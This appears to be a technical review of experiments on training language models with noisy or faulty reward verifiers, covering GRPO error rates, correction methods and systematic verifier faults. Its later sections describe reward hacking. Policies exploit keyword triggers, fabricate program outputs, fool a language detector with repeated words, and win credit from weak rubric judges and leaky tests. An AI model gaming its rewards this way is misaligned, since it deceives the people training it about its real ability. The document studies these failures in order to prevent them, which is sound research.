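Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times, for 1,410 updates each time. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
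|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The sign of $J$ determined the direction of learning, as the theory predicts. The gains were roughly proportional to $J$. The run with $J = 0.7$ made 73% of the clean run's gain, and the two runs with $J = 0.3$ averaged 31%. Slower learning produces this pattern when every run stops early.

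The collapse at $J = -0.1$ was much faster than expected for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suspect that the limit on response length is the cause. A deteriorating model may write longer responses, and the software gives a reward of zero to any that exceed the limit. Some of those would have been correct, so the cut-off adds false negatives and lowers $J$ further.

At $J = 0.3$, false positives lowered performance by 1.4 points more than false negatives did. Rad and colleagues link this difference to their formulas for the last stage of training, but those formulas predict an advantage for the verifier with only false positives. The earlier calculation for a mostly wrong policy fits better. It predicts a more than twofold difference in speed, and the measured gain was 1.8 times as large with only false negatives as with only false positives.

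### Flipping a whole group

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested whether it matters which verdicts flip together. They trained on 374 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and tested on 90 others. The reward was the share of a problem's three unit tests that a program passed. A response without a code block received a fixed penalty of −0.25, which the noise did not change.

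In their main experiment, each group of rollouts has a probability $p$ of a complete flip, in which every passed test counts as failed and every failed test as passed. A flip turns each reward $r_i$ into $1 - r_i$. The group's mean $m$ becomes $1 - m$, so each rollout's distance from the mean changes sign, while the standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage $A_i$ therefore becomes $-A_i$, and the average is

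$$(1-p)\,A_i + p\,(-A_i) = (1-2p)\,A_i$$

With a flip probability of $p = 0.2$, 80% of groups on average give exactly the clean update and the other 20% give its negative, so the expected advantage is 60% of the clean one. This factor, $1 - 2p$, equals $J$ because both error rates are $p$, and it is the same for every prompt.

Independent flips of single rollouts do more damage than group flips on very easy and very hard prompts. For a prompt that the policy solves 98% of the time, 10% independent flips shrink the expected advantage to about 35% of its clean value, compared with 80% for group flips. Independent flips can also create a signal where there should be none. If all eight rollouts are correct, a group flip marks them all as failed, so the advantages stay at zero. Independent 10% flips would give 57% of such groups mixed verdicts, and if only one verdict flips, that correct rollout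 gets an advantage of −2.65.

Plesner and colleagues compared four patterns of flips, all at a rate of 10%. The table gives the validation reward, as a percentage, at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B, best / final | GLM4 9B, best / final |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 90.0 / 88.4 | 90.5 / 88.4 |
| All test results in a group | 89.1 / 88.3 | 90.0 / 89.5 |
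| One test's results across a group | 89.3 / 88.1 | 89.1 / 86.9 |
| All test results of one rollout | 86.4 / 86.3 | 86.6 / 83.5 |
| Each test result separately | 85.4 / 85.2 | 87.5 / 86.4 |

With the first two patterns of noise, a group gets no signal if all its programs pass and fail the same tests. The last two still give such a group a signal, and they lower performance at the best checkpoint by 3 to 5 points. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

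Plesner and colleagues tested group flips on Qwen3 8B, with three to six runs at each rate. Averaged over two late evaluations, the loss in validation accuracy was less than 1 point at rates up to 20%, 1.4 points at 25%, 2.0 points at 30%, and much larger at 40% and above. The validation set has only 90 problems, so each is worth 1.1 points, and the 95% interval at 20% flips runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

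The measured tolerance to noise also depends on the metric. With 40% of rewards flipped, the share of problems solved on the first attempt peaked at 75.6%, compared with 81.4% for clean training. But the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded was the same with and without the flips.

A smaller experiment used GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Qwen3 8B's accuracy rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with clean rewards and to 60.3% with 30% group flips. The experiment used a different training algorithm and one run per setting, so it shows only that a model can still learn despite such noise outside programming.

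### Why group flips cannot rank the two errors

An earlier version of Plesner and colleagues' paper recommended that developers favor precision over recall, that is, worry more about false positives than false negatives. The revised version withdraws this as a general recommendation because the experiment with unequal error rates could not test it.

In that experiment, all the correct results in a group become failures with probability $a$, and all the incorrect ones become passes with probability $b$. The two changes are drawn separately. If only one happens, every verdict in the group is the same, so the advantages are zero. If both happen, the advantages reverse.

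| Effect on the group's advantages | Probability |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | $(1-a)(1-b)$ |
| Reversed | $ab$ |
| Zero | $a + b - 2ab$ |

Swapping $a$ and $b$ changes nothing in the table. For example, a 30% false negative rate with no false positives and a 30% false positive rate with no false negatives both erase 30% of groups and leave the rest intact. Any difference between two such runs must come from chance or from the format penalty.

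Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with model judges that predicted the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true reward peaked at 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's scores rose. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct outputs, but the smaller one had lower precision. The judges scored different policies, so the comparison doesn't show that lower precision caused the difference. Still, the loss with the smaller judge was about ten times the loss from 30% group flips.

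In a similar 2025 experiment, summarized by Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues flipped rewards by question and trained with PPO, the older algorithm that uses a critic. With rewards flipped on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% for clean training. At 50% it learned nothing, as expected at $J = 0$. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4.

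The starting score of 4.8% probably reflects unfinished or badly formatted answers more than a lack of mathematical skill. In tests by Cai and colleagues, the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 47.5% on the same problems without reinforcement learning, although it is a math specialist. If much of the gain came from learning to finish and format answers, the experiment overstates how well models learn mathematics from noisy rewards.

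### Can more rollouts make up for noise?

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, concluded that extra computation cannot close the gap left by a noisy verifier. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school word problems from GSM8K, with 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per prompt. They varied both of the verifier's error rates from 0 to 50%. They ran each of the 108 settings per model once, for a single pass through the data.

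For the larger model, they fitted this formula to the final accuracy $y$:

$$y = 0.508 + 0.565\rho_0 + 0.577\rho_1 - 0.936\rho_0^2 - 1.052\rho_1^2 - 1.978\rho_0\rho_1 + 0.034\log_2 G$$

The two error rates have similar coefficients, so accuracy depends almost entirely on their sum, which is $1 - J$. Each doubling of the rollouts adds 3.4 points. When both error rates are 40%, the predicted loss is about 18 points, and going from 8 to 32 rollouts recovers only 7 of them.

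This is roughly what the theory predicts. At $J = 0.2$, matching the signal-to-noise ratio of a perfect verifier takes about 25 times as many rollouts, and the main experiment went up to only four times as many. In a wider test with up to 64 rollouts, the extra computation did compensate for the noise. The larger model did better with 30% flips and 64 rollouts than with perfect rewards and four rollouts, and the smaller model did the same at 40% flips. More rollouts can therefore make up for a worse verifier, but the number needed rises steeply as $J$ falls.

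"Rate, not fate" concerns the number of updates, which is different from the number of rollouts. Mitsuhashi and colleagues fixed the number of updates at about 230, each on 32 prompts, which amounts to one pass through the data. They stopped there because training rewards had leveled off. But when errors fall in proportion to $1/t$, slow late progress can look like a plateau, and their learning curves show that noisy runs take considerably longer to reach their final level.

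The formula predicts that a verifier with a 30% false positive rate and no false negatives beats a perfect verifier by 8.5 points. Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that moderate false positives help and that false negatives always hurt. But the formula also predicts a gain of 7.9 points from a 27% false negative rate with no false positives. Both gains may be artifacts of fitting a quadratic curve to accuracy that stays level at low noise and falls sharply near $J = 0$.

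For the larger of the two models, which answers most problems correctly, predicted accuracy is about 2 points lower with a 50% false negative rate than with a 50% false positive rate. But for the smaller model, which gets about 40% right with clean rewards and eight rollouts, false positives at that rate lower accuracy by 14 points and false negatives by 10. This matches the theory's prediction that false positives do more harm while a policy is mostly wrong, though differences of a few points between single runs are weak evidence.

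### Why the reported losses differ

El Mansouri and colleagues report much larger losses. They flipped individual verdicts and trained five small models with Dr. GRPO, the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table compares two of their results with the others.

| Study | Model and task | What flips | $J$ | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Whole questions | 0.2 | 75.9% | 72.0% |
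| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | Whole groups | 0.4 | 89.0% | 87.0% |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | Single rollouts | 0.8 | 88.4% | 86.3% |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | Single rollouts | 0.7 | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Single rollouts | 0.7 | 74.3% | 69.4% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | Single rollouts | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% |

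Models tolerated the most reward corruption in experiments that flipped the rewards for whole groups or questions, so these results don't show that a model can withstand the same rate of independent errors.

Training budget explains part of the rest, including the losses of Rad and colleagues.

The KL penalty is a weaker explanation, at least where its size is known. Rad and colleagues used no penalty, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$, which by the earlier formula would hardly limit final accuracy even at $J = 0.2$. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a lower endpoint, which could matter in a run with a much larger $\beta$.

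Clipping probably matters more. The usual clipping rule stops rewarding an update once it has moved a token's probability by about 20%, which limits the effect of a single wrong verdict. El Mansouri and colleagues left this rule out of their main experiments. According to Gupta and Joshi, restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected noisy run's score by about 6 points. Some of the models lost about that much in total at $J = 0.7$.

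The same $J$ can also affect models very differently. At $J = 0.3$, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points on MATH, but Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2. The Llama model lost 1.8 points under the milder noise of $J = 0.7$, which suggests that chance alone can move these scores by a point or two.

Some models are unstable even with perfect rewards. In the MBPP experiments, Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 65.8% early in clean training and then fell to 50.5%. With 10% group flips, it ended at 54.2%. Lv and colleagues also saw this model collapse, so the noise may have aggravated an existing instability. The theory assumes small, stable updates, so it does not cover this kind of failure.

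### Tests of the corrections

Cai and colleagues tested their backward and forward corrections with $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$. They trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on math problems and evaluated each on six benchmarks with five random seeds. Both corrections beat uncorrected GRPO and came close to training on clean rewards. Citing the same paper, Gupta and Joshi report that uncorrected training also lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%.

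In a harder test, the false negative rate depended on the answer's format. It was 5% for answers in a standard format and 45% for risky ones, such as decimals or answers without the usual box. The false positive rate was 20% for all formats. A hash of the problem and response determined whether to flip each verdict, so the same response to the same problem always received the same verdict. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

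| Training | Correct at first attempt | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 39.7% |
| Uncorrected GRPO | 17.6% | 35.4% |
| Backward correction | 31.2% | 43.0% |
| Forward correction | 31.9% | 43.6% |

The 17.6% result is surprising. $J$ was 0.75 for standard formats and 0.35 for risky ones. On average, a correct answer earned at least 0.55, whatever its format, and a wrong one earned 0.2. The theory therefore predicts that uncorrected training should slowly improve the model, but it made the model worse. Neither correction uses an answer's format, so neither could have removed the dependence on format. Something else about uncorrected GRPO must have failed in this experiment.

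Cai and colleagues also tested the corrections with wrong estimates of the error rates. The true rates were still 0.1 and 0.2, and the estimates ranged from 0 to 0.2 for the first and from 0.1 to 0.3 for the second. The forward correction was largely unaffected. The backward correction still worked well when the estimates were too low but did worse when they were too high, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the greater variance from dividing by a smaller number.

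However, this test was mild. Changing one rate at a time moves the divisor $1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1$ only between 0.6 and 0.8, compared with a true value of 0.7. After the other rollouts' mean is subtracted, this changes the size of the update by at most 17% and has no other effect. The test does not cover the case where a developer misjudges a verifier with $J$ close to zero.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the backward correction with Dr. GRPO on more models and noise levels. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

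| Model and task | Clean | $J = 0.7$, uncorrected | $J = 0.7$, corrected | $J = 0.3$, uncorrected | $J = 0.3$, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 43.3 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 51.7 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 45.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

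The correction helped in every row, though it usually recovered only part of the loss. Further experiments replaced the simulated noise with real reward models with estimated error rates. On GSM8K, the correction added between 2.3 and 6.7 points. On APPS, a set of programming problems, it added 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another, using a reward model with an estimated $J$ of only 0.24.

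For standard GRPO, the version that also corrects the standard deviation raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.7% to 77.9% when $\rho_0 = 0.2$ and $\rho_1 = 0.1$, close to the 78.4% of clean training. With the two real reward models, it added 2.7 and 2.8 points.

### Where the gains come from

With random errors and a positive $J$, uncorrected training already moves in the right direction on average, so the gains need another explanation.

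For Dr. GRPO, the backward correction only multiplies the reward gradient by $1/J$, which is 1.4 at $J = 0.7$ and 3.3 at $J = 0.3$. The gains may therefore come simply from larger updates.

The results for Qwen3-0.6B fit this explanation. As $J$ falls, the benefit of the correction rises from 0.7 points at $J = 0.8$ to 1.8 at 0.7, 4.7 at 0.5, 6.1 at 0.3 and 8.0 at 0.1. Llama-3.2-1B shows no such pattern. Its largest benefit is 15.5 points at $J = 0.5$, and in three settings the corrected run beat the clean run, by up to 5.4 points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization. But the corrected update has the same average as the clean one and is noisier, so the clean run may have done poorly or used a learning rate that was too low.

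In three standard GRPO runs, El Mansouri and colleagues applied the correction that standardization cancels, so the differences from the uncorrected runs are one measure of how much runs vary. These differences were −0.3, −3.7 and +0.8 points. Correcting the standard deviation as well produced gains of 2 to 3 points, which are no larger than this variation. All three gains were positive, which is encouraging, but establishing their size would take repeated runs.

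In the experiments of Cai and colleagues, the corrected runs also skipped standardization, which alone could make training less sensitive to noise. With standardization, the squares of the eight advantages add up to eight in every group with mixed verdicts. A group of eight wrong rollouts with one accepted by mistake then has as much weight as a group split evenly between right and wrong answers. Without standardization, it has 44% as much. The difference could be large for a weak policy on hard problems, where many acceptances are mistakes.

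To separate these effects, a developer could run uncorrected training without standardization, or with the learning rate multiplied by $1/J$.

### Random rewards that raise scores

The main confound is the model being trained. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025), random rewards alone raised Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH-500. A reward independent of the response has $J = 0$, so according to the theory, the model should learn nothing from it.

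Researchers disagree about the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) examines one possibility, clipping. Suppose training makes several updates on the same batch, and clipping stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by 20%. A token with probability 0.9 can rise only to 1, a change of 11%, so clipping never stops its rise, but it does stop a fall at 0.72. If random rewards push the token up and down equally often, its probability rises on balance. A token with probability 0.1 has no such advantage, because clipping stops it at 0.12 on the way up and 0.08 on the way down. Random rewards can thus make a policy more likely to produce the outputs it already favors, which raises accuracy if those outputs are usually correct.

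Another possibility is that the model saw the test problems before reinforcement learning. Promptfoo's *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Makes Models Faster, Not Smarter*, a company blog post that summarizes the debate, reports that the gains were strongest on Qwen2.5-Math and did not consistently appear on Llama 3 or OLMo 2. It also reports that only accurate rewards helped on datasets free of this contamination. But clipping could also produce differences between models, since their existing behavior differs, so a failure to replicate the gains on Llama doesn't show which explanation is right.

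Zhu and Kang (2026) reject the broader conclusion that noise is harmless, based on experiments with wrong labels drawn from a model's own errors. The effect of random rewards is also not universal among Qwen models. At $J = 0$, Rad and colleagues saw a gain of only 0.6 points on Python problems, and Lv and colleagues saw no learning on math with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

The dispute affects how much the correction experiments prove. Cai and colleagues trained four models, two of them from the Qwen2.5-Math family, and the test with format-dependent noise used only one of those two. Its rise from 20.3% to 31.9% does not by itself show that the corrected reward taught it mathematics. Comparisons between training methods are safer, but methods that weight rollouts differently may also trigger clipping to different degrees. A developer can check for this by training another copy of the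 model on random rewards, given at the same rate as the real verifier accepts responses.

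## Experiments with systematic errors

Random errors mostly slow training, by an amount that can be roughly estimated from the two error rates. Egashira and colleagues built verifiers with known faults to test what happens when errors follow a pattern. The policy had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can compute the exact answer, they could record the oracle reward throughout training while giving the policy only the faulty one.

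The experiments used two base models, which had no instruction tuning, and trained them for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems, with four rollouts per problem. Both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect verifier.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Each faulty verifier was exact apart from one added rule. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems after training, in percent.

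| Added rule | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | Clean training |
| Accept half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Reject half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Reject correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accept answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accept any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
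| Accept any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the level reached with clean rewards. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls well below that level. In a collapse, it falls, in these experiments almost to zero. The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

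When the verifier randomly rejected half of its correct answers, OLMo was still 13.5 points short of the clean run, so "delay" understates the effect in this case. The gap fits the earlier calculation that false negatives slow the last stretch of training most.

Systematic false negatives caused only delays because the policy could learn to avoid what triggered them. The most extreme verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic. The policy could not learn to avoid false negatives in this way if a verifier rejected every answer in a whole subject.

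The plateaus occurred because almost every rollout eventually received the same reward, so the advantages were close to zero and learning stopped. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Some of the improvement before that point may also have been shallow. Less random sampling alone raised the untrained Qwen model's accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%, not far below the 64.3% the model reached with "Certainly".

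### Conditional advantage

The two keyword rules differ only in the word they reward, yet Qwen ended at 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". The gap comes from what else the policy wrote when it used each word. It put "Certainly" at the start and then worked through the problem as usual, but it used "python" by writing something resembling a Python program, followed by an invented output. Rewarding "python" therefore also reinforced making up the answer.

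Egashira and colleagues measure this association with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that response $y_i$ would get from a perfect verifier. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, the two correct ones each had an advantage of 1.73, and the six wrong ones each had −0.58. A trigger that appears in one correct and one wrong rollout therefore has a conditional advantage of 0.58, while one that appears only in wrong rollouts has a conditional advantage of −0.58.

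To test whether this number predicts the outcome, they repeated the experiment on OLMo with about 60 three-word phrases, training one model for each. The phrases had appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward | Learned behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Uses the phrase in its addition steps |
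| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Uses the phrase in its first step |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Solves the problem without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeats the prompt instead of answering |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct solutions, which led to a plateau. Among phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the frequent ones caused collapse. The rarer ones died out even though the verifier rewarded every response that contained one, presumably because correct solutions spread faster and rarely contained these phrases.

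The two predictors roughly correspond to the two terms in Moya and colleagues' formula, conditional advantage to leakage and initial frequency to hack bias.

The prediction is only a tendency. For example, training with the verifier for "python" collapsed even though the verifier's false positive rate was very low at the start. Single words followed the trend less consistently than phrases did, perhaps because one word can belong to several behaviors. The "rare" phrases still appeared in about one in twenty responses, so the experiment provides little evidence about triggers that the policy produces once in a thousand attempts.

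A trigger does no harm if the model never produces it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python" during training, so the false positive rate stayed at zero and the model learned about as well as with a perfect verifier.

### When a lower error rate does more harm

Qwen lost 3.4 points when the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but it lost 85 points under the "python" rule, which at first accepted far fewer wrong answers. In a more controlled comparison, Egashira and colleagues took the rule that accepts approximate answers and cut its accepted interval in half, so that it covered only answers above the true value or only answers below it. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers than the original, but training with it gave worse final results, especially for OLMo. A one-sided interval can reward consistent overestimates or underestimates,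 whereas an interval centered on the true value still rewards aiming for that value.

The same verifier can also affect two policies differently. Accepting approximate answers made the base models plateau, but it made the instruction-tuned model collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. The instruction-tuned model could already produce nearly correct answers, so the loose reward provided little signal for improvement.

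Errors can also interact. When a verifier combined the "Certainly" rule with the rejection of English, Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped producing the English keyword and was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely under the same combination, although it had not collapsed under either rule alone.

The harm also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, training slowed but no longer collapsed permanently. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger, and training was close to that with clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity comes from the oracle reward, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that a wrong answer with the keyword earned 0.5 on average, while a correct answer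 earned 1. A second check that vetoed the exploit half the time would create the same difference in reward, so it may not have to catch every exploit to prevent a collapse.

### Occasional use of a perfect verifier

A developer who can run only a few trusted checks might use them at regular intervals during training. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a faulty verifier and a perfect one. For the faults that caused plateaus, using the perfect verifier every tenth step was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. With "python", the same schedule only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing the collapse required using the perfect verifier every second step.

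In most cases the policy kept using the trigger, and the faulty verifier's false positive rate still rose to 100%. The policy learned to combine the trigger with correct work. Once every response contains the trigger, the faulty verifier gives them all the same reward, and its steps contribute no gradient. Only the steps with the perfect verifier still update the policy, so training is slow but relies only on correct rewards.

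Collapse is harder to prevent when the faulty verifier rewards inventing a program's output, because that conflicts with solving the problem, and nine faulty steps can reverse the progress from one good step. The two verifiers rarely conflict when the faulty one rewards the word "Certainly", since a correct solution can include the word and still be correct.

### Wrong answer keys

The triggers above are artificial, but most large datasets contain wrong reference answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems whose reference answers were the model's own mistakes. They kept 12,769 problems after removing those whose supposedly wrong reference answers were correct.

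A model trained with every label wrong scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on problems from two math competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so it had probably learned little beyond the format. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

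A model's own mistakes are especially harmful as labels because the policy already tends to produce them. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label active if the policy can produce it as an answer and inactive otherwise. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the policy earned 149% more reward on average from the wrong labels than from correct ones, because repeating a familiar mistake was easier than solving the problem.

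The distinction does not explain every result. Random integers between 1 and 1,000 should be nearly inactive as labels, yet training on them left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. Chance matches may be responsible, because when only one rollout in a group of 16 matches the label, it gets an advantage of 3.87, however poor its reasoning.

Zhu and Kang also tested the forward correction of Cai and colleagues with half the labels wrong. Even with the true error rates, it did only about as well as uncorrected GRPO, as did four other GRPO variants. All five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below training with correct labels.

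The failure follows from the negative $J$ of prompts with a wrong key. If the average false negative rate is 0.5, the forward correction gives accepted responses a weight of +0.5 and rejected ones −0.5:

| Response | Prompt with a correct key | Prompt with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| The mistake in the wrong key | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Any other mistake | −0.5 | −0.5 |

On half of the prompts, the correction discourages the right answer and promotes the mistake. Knowing the average error rates doesn't help, because they don't show which answer keys are wrong.

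Errors by human annotators caused similar losses. BIRD is a collection of questions paired with database queries that should answer them. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of these pairs by hand and had to correct 62%. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original versions, and the forward correction did not consistently reduce the gap. Correcting the labels themselves worked, but two people had to work on every question.

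### Leaky unit tests

Faulty unit tests did far less damage in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a study that preregistered its main analyses before collecting data. It trained two groups of models on the same 250 MBPP tasks, with the same random seeds. One group received rewards from the original unit tests, and the other from the much larger test suite in the extended version of MBPP. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five 400-step runs for each test suite.

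The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks. The study ruled out a loss of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Training reward was therefore a poor measure of ability, and the false positives did little measurable harm.

Leaky tests and wrong keys are both systematic errors tied to particular prompts. A leaky test usually accepts the correct program as well, so $J$ stays positive on most tasks and the policy can still learn, whereas a wrong key penalizes the correct answer.

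The policy also had no general trick for exploiting the faulty tests. In the largest cluster of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, and the share of these mistakes did not grow during training. This held even though, in 12% of groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so training reinforced only faulty code in those groups.

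The errors might have needed more time to spread, so the study trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth. For one of them, however, the test would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time.

A more serious limitation is that the main model learned little from either set of tests. Its accuracy on new tasks from the same collection rose by less than 3 points with both sets, which left little room for the faulty tests to do worse. The result also comes from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters writing short functions. A stronger model working on a large code repository has many more ways to pass a weak test.

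### Weak judges and poor rubrics

For open-ended questions, a model judge often grades each response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. This reward can be wrong because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves out something important.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models served as the reference. Before training, the weak judge disagreed with the panel on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria. The strong judge disagreed on 8% in both subjects.

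To follow exploitation, they looked at criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and counted how many the whole panel rejected:

| Judge and subject | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 39% | 65% |
| Weak, science | 63% | 75% |
| Strong, medical | 15–21% throughout | No upward trend |
| Strong, science | 19–28% throughout | No upward trend |

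The weak judge had an error rate of 17%, but by the end of medical training, most of the apparent progress it rewarded was false. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

In this experiment, the weak judge credited responses that met only part of a criterion, implied the required content without stating it, or merely covered the right topic. The number of these errors grew during training, but their mix barely changed, and no single trick dominated as one did in the keyword experiments. The strong judge made the same kinds of errors about a seventh as often.

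Training with the strong judge did not correct the flaws in the rubrics. When frontier models judged with the rubric, they preferred the model trained on medical data with the strong judge to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same frontier models preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness.

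The likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. A long answer that mentions everything scores well on such rubrics. The strong judge still roughly halved the decline in overall quality on medical questions. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not test whether rewriting the rubrics would remove the remaining decline.

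They also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They showed the policy the rubric, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely those responses became when the rubric was removed. This gap narrowed while training was improving the policy. With the weak judge, it stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The gap can help researchers decide when to stop training, but it doesn't identify which rewards are wrong. It tracked the panel's scores closely in all four main runs, though Moya and colleagues showed that no such signal can be reliable in every case.

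### How well toy triggers represent real verifiers

Evidence from model judges supports the main idea behind conditional advantage. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus for one feature, such as self-praise or certain words, to an otherwise ordinary judge. For the first 60 steps, they measured an odds ratio, which is above 1 when the feature appears more often in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

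The policy began exploiting the bonus after 68 to 116 steps in the three runs where this ratio was above 0.9, and after 301 to 478 steps in the three where it was lower. In two other runs the policy never exploited the bonus, probably because it rarely produced the feature. However, the triggers were still artificial, and six runs is a small sample.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used flaws that real judges already had. Some judges accept a response consisting of a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". Such responses contain no solution, so their conditional advantage is never positive, and frequency becomes the main question. For each pattern, they calculated its exposure before training:

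$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of responses per training step, $\hat p$ is the share of responses that show the pattern, and FPR is the share of responses with the pattern that the judge accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 1% of responses and passes 80% of the time has an exposure of about 2. A pattern that always passes but makes up only 0.1% of responses has an exposure of about 0.26.

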